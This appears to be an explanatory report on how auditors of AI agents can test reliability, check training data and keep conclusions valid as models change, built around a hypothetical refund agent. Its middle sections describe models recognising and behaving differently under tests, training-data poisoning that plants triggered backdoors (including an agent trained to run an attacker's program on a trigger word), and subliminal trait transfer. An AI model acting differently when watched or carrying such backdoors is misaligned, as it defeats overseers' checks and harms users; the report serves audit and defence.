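Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers stopped expecting tests to prove that critical software was safe enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

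Developers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but reaching the target this way can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on about 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would take about 340,000 years.

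Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program can infer from a period without failures. By their formula, the program has only a 50% chance of surviving another period of the same length. If the refund agent had worked for one month without a mistake, its chance of working through the next year without one would be 1 in 13.

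Other evidence helps only modestly. Suppose a developer's last eight models all met a strict reliability target, and nothing else is known about its methods. Littlewood and Strigini would put the chance that the ninth also meets it at 9 in 10, provided it is similar to the others. They found that a good record combined with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

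These results have an exception that applies to many AI products. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. The refund agent handles cases all day, but the auditor can run thousands of simulated cases at once. If each costs 5 cents, 3 million cases cost $150,000, which is expensive but possible. Looking back at their work in a short paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test software works and whether it judges the answers correctly. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

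Traceability and code coverage don't work for a trained network, so an AI standard has to rely more heavily on tests than DO-178C does. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its highest level but recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very hard.

Where possible, it is better to prevent rare and expensive failures with ordinary software outside the model, as the payment tool does with its $500 limit. Engineers can read the tool's code and test the limit directly, so the auditor can support the claim that no refund exceeds $500 without knowing how often the model makes mistakes.

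### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A payment tool cannot stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison gas, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often the model itself fails, even when failures are rare. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), even a failure rate of one in a billion could produce many failures if more than a billion people ran agents continuously.

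Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal calculations so that it gives harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each counts as one-thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.1 failures in 500 answers, or 1 in 5,000. The method gave about the same results as ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

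In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers with the original model, not an altered one, and repeatedly shift their effort to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in a failure. Both methods use information from inside the model, which the retailer doesn't have. An auditor of the developer could use them if the developer agreed.

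*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how risk grows with the number of users. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, whereas a normal test records only whether it did. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extended it to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

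Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for a forecast of events nobody has seen, but too coarse for a pass mark. The refund agent would pass at a true rate of 1 in 2,000 and fail at 1 in 500, and such a forecast couldn't tell the two apart. Auditors can already use these methods to decide where to look for failures. A standard shouldn't accept them as the only support for a conclusion until researchers have tested them on current models and on agents. Angell and colleagues studied only small models that answered a single message without reasoning first.

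### Users who attack on purpose

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in the test and after release come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. The 3/*n* bound depends on the same assumptions. The bound works for customers with broken lamps, who don't choose their words to find the agent's weak points, but not for fraudsters, who do. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who can automate 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A fraudster who finds a wording that works half the time can sell it to others, and the rate measured in the test then no longer predicts the rate after release.

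The auditor can still collect useful evidence by measuring how much effort it takes to make the system fail. For example, the auditor might report that five experienced testers, who could read the refund policy but not the agent's instructions, each tried for 40 hours to get an unauthorised refund and found two ways to do it. An insurer can compare this with the effort a criminal would make for a $500 refund. If the testers find nothing, the auditor shouldn't convert that into a failure rate, because 200 hours of related attempts by five people aren't independent trials.

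### Graders that make mistakes

Someone or something has to decide whether each refund was authorised. The payment tool's records show when the refund agent sent money, so only those cases need checking. About 15% of cases end in a refund, so a test of 3,000 cases produces around 450 refunds, which a person can check in 15 hours at two minutes each. The 3-million-case test would produce 450,000 refunds and take 15,000 hours to check, so the auditor would probably use another AI model as the grader. With a chatbot that gives medical advice, every answer would need checking, because any of them could be wrong.

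The grader's missed errors are a bigger problem than its false alarms because nobody reviews them. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 200 correct refunds, it produces about 2,250 false alarms in the large test, which a person can clear in 75 hours. But if it misses one wrong refund in five, a clean result on 3 million cases supports a bound of 1.25 in a million instead of 1 in a million. If it misses nine in ten, the bound is 10 in a million.

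The auditor can measure the grader's miss rate by mixing in a few hundred refunds that experts already know to be wrong. These planted errors should resemble real ones, or the grader will look better than it is. Another common check is to use a second grader. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test of models that control robots, used two AI graders from different model families to decide whether a model suspected a test. The graders agreed closely, scoring 0.85 to 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests the graders are consistent, but they can still share a mistake. If both misread the same clause of the refund policy, they will make the same errors and still agree. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that a grader doesn't detect.

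### Models that recognise a test

AI models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, much as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so test results may not reflect their usual behaviour. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like in 76% to 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model tested did best, and companies have since released newer ones.

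This measures an ability that the researchers drew out by asking, but models also show signs of it unprompted. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), researchers who examined a Claude model's internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to detect this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested during its tasks, and treats that rate as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without writing so.

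It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a suspected test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not account for the whole gap, because an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test where the right behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

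Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are more convincing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which researchers inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning, which changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites other work in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they stated that they were in a test. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

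The evidence doesn't support a general correction factor, but it is strong enough that an auditor can't assume that recognising a test has no effect on the system's behaviour. More trials don't help if the system recognises those as tests too. Suppose the refund agent pays a wrong refund in 1 of 5,000 cases when it recognises a test and in 1 of 500 otherwise. It would pass a large test with artificial customers and then pay 400 wrong refunds a month.

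For the refund agent, the auditor's best remedy is to skip the simulation and check the refunds in 10,000 closed cases drawn at random from last month's records. The agent could not have recognised these cases as a test, because the auditor chose them afterwards. The sample should also reflect the real mix of ordinary customers. It will include only about 100 attempts to trick the agent, so the auditor still needs a separate test of how the agent handles them.

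An unreleased model has no records from live use, and waiting for real failures is unacceptable when one failure could kill people. A partial substitute is to take real conversations and replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model. Li and colleagues found that this leaves some clues that the conversation is a test. Even when they replaced the last nine messages, the models' judgements depended on which company's model had taken part in the original conversation. They recommend that evaluators report how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A standard that requires this would need to prescribe how to measure recognisability, since one fixed set of questions understated some models' ability to spot tests.

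### What a sampling clause has to specify

Drafters have no finished clause to copy. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance for automated tests of language models and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A response from Princeton, *NIST benchmark reliability*, drew on more than 500 test runs with 14 models and argued that the guidance should treat reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy alone isn't enough. But the statistical methods are old and well understood, so a standard could already require every test plan to settle the following points before the test begins.

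| Point to settle | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Population | Cases closed last month, drawn at random |
| Settings | The production configuration, including temperature |
| Independent trial | One customer's case; repeated runs of a case add nothing to the count |
| Sample size and pass mark | 10,000 cases, at most four unauthorised refunds, 95% confidence |
| Attempts to trick the agent | 300 different scripted attempts without a payout, plus 200 hours of work by skilled testers |
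| Grading | A person checks every refund paid; a second person rechecks a sample |
| Recognition of tests | None possible for the live cases; for the scripted attempts, a comparison with similar live ones |
| Reporting | All test runs, including any that the auditor stopped early |

The standard should set the confidence level and the rule for counting repeated runs, and require auditors to report every run, because an auditor or client could otherwise adjust these to get a better result. The population, sample size and pass mark have to vary with the product. For example, a test of a factory's crack detector would use images instead of customer cases, and could omit the entry on whether the system recognises that it is being tested.

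The clause also has to limit the conclusion when the auditor can't settle one of these points. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit protocol that produces a restricted claim instead of a score. If the auditor tested only simulated customers and has no evidence about whether the agent recognises them as simulated, the auditor could report that the agent paid unauthorised refunds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated cases. The insurer would then have to decide how much to rely on the simulation.

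## Gathering evidence about training data

Testing the refund agent on even 10,000 well-chosen cases shows only how it handles cases of that kind. Assurance in other fields also relies on records of how a product was made. An auditor can trace the value of the furniture maker's stock to the timber suppliers' invoices, and a reviewer of aviation software can trace a line of code to a requirement. A maker of brake discs keeps the steel mill's certificate for each batch, because a disc made of poor steel can pass every factory test and still crack two years later.

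The training data is the closest thing a trained model has to a specification. Nobody at the developer writes down how the model should answer a customer who threatens to complain. The model learns this from examples, and if the staff in most of them give in, the model may give in too. But the data is a poor specification, because nobody can read billions of documents and predict what the model will do, as an engineer can with a written requirement. Records of the data therefore can't replace tests, but they help an auditor decide what to test. They can also reveal that a good test result is misleading, for example because the model saw the answers during training.

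### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had changed the questions and added companies. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

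The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers some of what an auditor would ask about.

| Auditor's question | Why it matters | What the EU summary has to cover |
|---|---|---|
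| Where did the data come from, and did the developer have the right to use it? | A lawsuit could force the developer to pay damages or change the model | Large public datasets by name, the most heavily scraped websites, general descriptions of other sources |
| What did the developer filter out? | Illegal or dangerous material may remain | Removal of illegal content, and respect for owners' refusals of data mining |
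| Does the data contain the test questions? | The model may have memorised the answers | Nothing |
| Could someone have tampered with the data? | A hidden behaviour may survive ordinary tests | Nothing |
| Which parts did other models write? | The new model may inherit their faults | Names of the models used if they are on the market, otherwise a description |

Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources in the summary, and they give the total amount of data only in very broad ranges. The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't check whether a developer used a particular work. The summary is therefore the developer's own statement, without an independent conclusion.

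Developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, and by early December there were 80 on *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most other large developers got similar grades. The best grades went to small developers with open models, such as Pleias. A missing summary isn't always a sign of secrecy. The lab found none for several of IBM's Granite models, but IBM got 95 points in the transparency index, the highest score in the index's history.

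The gaps are often in details that an auditor would need. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that in August most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version they had used. The archive changes over time, so a reader can't work out which pages the model was trained on. No developer had listed the websites it scraped, although the template asks for them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many of the requests concerned copyright.

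A court case over Google's Gemini chatbot shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish even one fact about a model's training data. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, brought a claim over the chatbot's use of its articles, and a Budapest court asked the EU's Court of Justice about training too. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court of Justice to treat the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on those articles.

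### How a few documents can plant a behaviour

Even if a summary covers 99.9% of the training data, the missing 0.1% can be enough to plant a behaviour in the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes what was then the largest experiment on this, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model that learned the connection would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

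One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and this didn't dilute the attack. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would have been 260 million tokens for the largest model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. Anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages could attempt this attack.

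Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and does little harm, and the researchers didn't test whether it would survive fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned data, then turned them into agents with clean data. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes but taught the models to download and run an attacker's program whenever a file path contained "anthropic". With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent did this on 93% of the test prompts at least once in 32 attempts. Larger models were more vulnerable, and the attack still worked occasionally when the poisoned share was 1 in 200,000.

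Ordinary tests didn't reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On everyday commands without the trigger, the poisoned agents never ran the attacker's program.

Later training sometimes removes a planted behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a round of clean training on human preferences deactivated a behaviour planted during fine-tuning. A similar round had almost no effect in Hu and colleagues' study, which may be because they planted the behaviour earlier and in more varied documents. An auditor therefore can't assume that a developer's clean fine-tuning has removed behaviours planted in the web data.

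### Traits that pass between models

Developers increasingly train models on text from other models, which can pass on traits even when the text doesn't refer to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model that behaved harmfully produced harmful behaviour too.

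Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) got a similar result with ordinary sentences in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. A model that had been told to love dolphins reworded sentences on unrelated subjects, and another model checked that the meaning stayed the same. A copy trained on these sentences chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on a neutral model's versions. Sentences that insulted dolphins worked almost as well. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, so the method is unreliable.

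*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from a particular fine-tuning method, LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one test, 50% of a model's answers named wolves when it had the same instructions as in training, compared with 13% without them and 9% before training. These results are strong evidence that the effect is fragile in open models, but they don't settle whether it is fragile in the OpenAI models used in the original experiment, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

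Some kinds of data may also pass on traits more readily than others. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which natural language passed a trait between models of different designs, while number sequences mostly did not. Filtering does little when the text contains no visible sign of the trait, and according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing prevention methods require knowing the trait in advance. An auditor with access to a model's weights may soon be able to identify an inherited trait from the weights alone. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues did this for nearly every model they tested in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

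The evidence is too mixed to justify banning model-written data, but it does justify a precaution that takes little effort. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers record which model wrote which data and test that model directly for unwanted behaviour. The EU summary must already include part of this record.

### Ways to check the data without publishing it

An auditor doesn't need the data to be public. The available methods differ greatly in what they can show.

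| Method | What it can show | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling on the developer's premises | Roughly how much of each common kind of material the data contains, and whether filters worked | Staff time and access to the site | Usable now if the developer agrees |
| Signed provenance records | Who supplied each dataset, and that nobody has changed it since | Low if the developer starts before training, but hard to reconstruct later | The technology is mature, but a standard would have to define the contents |
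| Tests for contamination | Whether the model has probably seen the test questions | A search of the data, or a set of new questions | Usable now |
| Proof of training on declared data | Whether the declared data is most of what the developer used | Extra computing, plus access to data and weights | Experimental |
| Behavioural tests alone | How the system handles inputs like those tested | Only the tests themselves | Usable now |

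Sampling works well for anything common. If an auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds no medical records, such records probably make up less than 0.1% of the data. At a minute per document, that takes 50 hours. Sampling is impractical for finding 250 poisoned documents. If all the documents in the 13-billion-weight model's data were equally long, the auditor would have to read more than 1.8 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. That would take about 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work, and the auditor would still have to recognise a poisoned document that looks like a technical note.

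A signed provenance record typically contains a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. Altering even one character of the file changes the hash. The supplier signs the hash together with a statement of where the material came from and on what terms. If a developer swaps the dataset for another, the new dataset's hash won't match the signed one. But if the dataset included a poisoned web page from the beginning, the record would still be valid. The record also doesn't show that the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else.

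An auditor with access to the training data can check for contamination by using software to search all of it for the test questions, though the search may miss translations and rewordings. Without access, the auditor can write new questions of the same difficulty. If a model gets 90% on 400 published questions and 75% on 400 new ones, chance can't plausibly explain the gap, and memorised answers are a likely cause. This problem mostly doesn't arise for the refund agent, because last month's cases didn't exist when the developer trained the model. The auditor should still ask whether the developer has since updated the model using the retailer's conversations.

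*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check whether a developer trained on the data it declares. Before training, the developer commits to a random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. During training, it saves copies of the model at intervals. The auditor later receives the data, the code and the saved copies, repeats a few stretches of training and compares the results with the copies. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

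Repeating the whole training run would cost too much, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper check. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer claims to have used certain documents between the fifth and sixth saved copies of the model, the sixth should be noticeably better at predicting them than the fifth. The auditor can test this on a small sample of documents from each interval between copies. The check can take as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original run.

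Choi and colleagues' method caught every attack they tried from earlier research, but they don't claim that it is provably secure, and it would almost certainly miss a change of only a few documents. It could expose a developer that secretly trained on a huge pirated library, but probably not one whose data contained 250 poisoned pages. A full cryptographic proof would be stronger, but in 2023 they considered it impractically slow.

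Behavioural tests need no cooperation from the developer, so auditors of rented models mostly have to rely on them. These tests can't rule out a planted behaviour, because the attacker can choose any trigger and the auditor would have to guess it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, an auditor who never used a file path containing the trigger word would have passed the agent.

Together, the methods help with most of the auditor's questions. Signed records commit the developer to what it declared, the training check makes a large undeclared dataset risky to hide, and searches find known test questions. None of them reliably detects small-scale deliberate tampering. A standard could therefore require conclusions about the sources, the filters and the overlap with tests, but it shouldn't require an auditor to conclude that nobody has poisoned the data. It could instead require the auditor to report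 what the developer did to prevent poisoning, such as restricting who can add datasets and looking for suspicious groups of new web pages.

### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have three main reasons to keep training data from outsiders. How they choose and prepare the data affects how good a model is, so competitors would like to know. The data may include users' private conversations. And a list of sources could help copyright owners sue. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

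The Commission accepted the first reason to some extent, and the template asks for less detail about licensed and private data than about public datasets. The think tank Open Future is more sceptical. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers may be reluctant to admit that they all rely on essentially the same public material. If so, the real secrets are in how they select and mix the data, and a list of the main sources would reveal little.

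These arguments against publication are much weaker against a confidential audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and product testing laboratories. It suggests showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This answers the worry about competitors and, if the auditors take no copies, reduces the risk to users' privacy.

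*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes another scheme, which would let the auditor see even less. The developer would first file only hashes of its training records. Later, a computer cluster that both sides trust would check the records, and the auditor would learn whether they comply with the rules without seeing the raw data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that simpler schemes that rely on encryption still require someone to decrypt the weights to run the checks.

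Confidential access does less to ease developers' worry about lawsuits, because a court might order the auditor to hand over working papers despite a confidentiality agreement. A standard can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by having auditors answer set questions and keep only the evidence that supports their answers. A developer that suspects it used pirated books would still have a reason to refuse access. A standard has no reason to protect that interest, though it is understandable. If the developer refuses, the auditor should report this and give no conclusion about the data.

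### What the report on the refund agent must disclaim

Since the retailer can't provide the training data, the auditor can only read the developer's EU summary, if there is one, and ask the developer to confirm a few points in writing. That may be enough to identify the main sources, but not to check them.

The auditor can still reach a conclusion about unauthorised refunds, because the tests measure refunds directly. But without the training data, that conclusion may only hold for requests like those tested. Suppose someone has published a few hundred web pages in which customer service assistants approve every request that mentions "form 27-K", and the developer's scraper collected them. None of last month's customers mentioned the form, so the agent passes. The next month, the person who wrote the pages could mention the form and get unauthorised refunds.

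The Commission has a useful precedent for wording the gap. Under its European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of older models who can't supply some of the information for the summary have to state what is missing and justify it. The report on the refund agent could do the same with a paragraph like this:

> We did not examine the model's training data, because the retailer has no access to it and the developer did not provide it. We give no conclusion on where the data came from, whether the developer has the right to use it, or whether anyone tampered with it. Our results apply to requests like those we tested, but not to requests that use a hidden trigger planted during training.

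An auditor who also cites the model's benchmark results should state in the report that nobody has checked whether the model saw the questions in training.

The insurer gets a warning from this wording, but its losses don't fall. The retailer can reduce them by adding a second limit to the payment tool. The agent normally pays about 1,000 refunds a day, or roughly 40 an hour. If the tool stopped after 100 refunds in an hour until an employee had checked them, a sudden wave of fraud could cost at most 100 × $500 = $50,000 before the check.

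## Keeping an audit conclusion valid when the model changes

An audit of the furniture maker's 2025 accounts stays correct because nobody can change what the company earned that year. A kettle's certificate covers a design, which the factory keeps using until it applies for a new certificate. The report on the refund agent covers a system that the retailer and its supplier can change on any day. The insurer uses the report to judge next month's losses, but the agent may work differently by then.

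### How the system in service departs from the audited one

Six kinds of change can affect the refund agent.

| Change | Who can make it | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer, by training a new model | Change any answer |
| New fine-tuning | The developer, or a customer that pays for it | Make the agent friendlier and less willing to refuse |
| New instructions or filters | The retailer | Lead to more refunds because of one added sentence about kindness |
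| New tools | The retailer | Let the agent do things that no test covered |
| Routing between models | The developer or a reseller | Send some cases to a cheaper model, for example at busy times |
| Unannounced update | The developer or a reseller | Change the model or its settings on a date that the retailer doesn't know |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) also considers changes in the organisation around the system. If the retailer's employee stops checking large refunds in the evening, losses rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

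Configuration drift occurs when such changes accumulate until the audit results no longer apply to the system in service. Over three months, the retailer might reword four instructions and loosen a filter, and the supplier might start storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Each change looks minor to the person who approves it, and nobody decides to replace the audited agent.

Changing an AI agent's settings can affect its behaviour more than changing the model's weights. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on the open model Qwen3.5-27B, first with its default settings and then with other settings that a provider might legitimately use, such as reasoning switched off. Three of these settings changes moved the agent's behaviour further from the default than three alterations to the model itself did. One of those alterations removed the model's tendency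 to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary coding tasks give a model few reasons to refuse, so the missing refusals probably rarely showed. An auditor therefore can't judge how serious a change is by whether the weights changed, or by how different the agent looks on everyday work.

### Repeating the audit

The strictest rule is that every change ends the conclusion and requires a new audit. This suits the factory's crack detector, which may run unchanged for two years. For the refund agent, a 10,000-case test produces about 1,500 refunds, which take a person 50 hours to check. If the retailer changed something every week, the checking alone would take 2,600 hours a year, more than one full-time job. The rule would also discourage repairs. A retailer that discovers a trick that works on the agent should block it the same day, but the fix would end the conclusion because it is a change.

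Testing at fixed intervals costs less and is easier to plan, but losses can build up between tests. ISO certifiers visit about once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Suppose that the day after a quarterly test, a new instruction raises unauthorised refunds to 5 per 1,000 cases. The agent then issues 1,000 of these refunds a month, and by the next test the insurer could have lost $1.5 million, although it had agreed to risk only $300,000 over three months.

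The speed of AI progress makes long intervals between audits harder to defend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. At that pace, it grows about tenfold between yearly audits and by about 80% between quarterly ones.

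In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's models complete inside the company, and 41 times longer for Google.

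Naam's objection matters for forecasts of AI's economic effects, but it does little to reassure an auditor, because developers replace their models whether or not it is correct. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

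A yearly audit is probably frequent enough for a developer's governance, which changes slowly. It can't support a claim that a developer's models are incapable of something dangerous, because the developer will have newer models long before the next audit. A refund agent running on a frozen model keeps the same capabilities, but fraudsters can use the newest models to find better ways to trick it. The results of the agent's attack tests should therefore expire after a few months, even if the agent hasn't changed.

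### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices improve their AI without applying again for each change. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the agency authorises both. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA (2025) has since reissued, recommends that the plan have three parts. For software that detects tumours in chest scans, they might be as follows.

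| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining the model so that it also works with a new brand of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | On scans kept out of training, the new version must find at least 90% of tumours |
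| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests address those risks | Better results on the new scanner might come with worse results on old ones, so the test includes both |

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting input from new equipment and, in some cases, adapting the device to a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The agency will consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those changes.

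A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new authorisation. If it releases a significant change without one, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can have it seized. A company that breaks the rules of a voluntary certificate usually risks only losing the certificate.

The FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes for approving devices, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. In 2024, only 28 of the 168 AI devices it authorised had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology.

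One manufacturer, IMVARIA, has published the results of an update under such a plan. Its software, Fibresolve, helps doctors recognise a scarring disease of the lungs from CT scans. Version 2 also takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of detecting more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 80% of the others. It also required version 2 to be less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure. Version 2 detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 41.0% and 86.6% for version 1.

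Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise. The versions disagreed on only 10 of the 300. The 95% range for version 2's detection rate was about 21 points wide, but the range for the difference between the two was only about 10 points wide. An auditor who wants to know whether an update made the model worse can therefore learn more from rerunning old cases than from drawing the same number of new ones.

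The study's conclusion also depends heavily on the pass marks. A true loss of nearly 10 points would have been within the margin, even though version 2 would then have missed about a quarter of the patients that version 1 detects. If IMVARIA tests many more versions on these 300 patients, it may end up with software that works better on them than on other patients.

The retailer could write a similar plan for its own changes, such as rewording an instruction. But it can't describe the supplier's next model, because it doesn't know what the supplier will change. The supplier would have a different problem, because the FDA's method depends on a defined intended use and a general-purpose model has none.

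### The EU's test for a substantial modification

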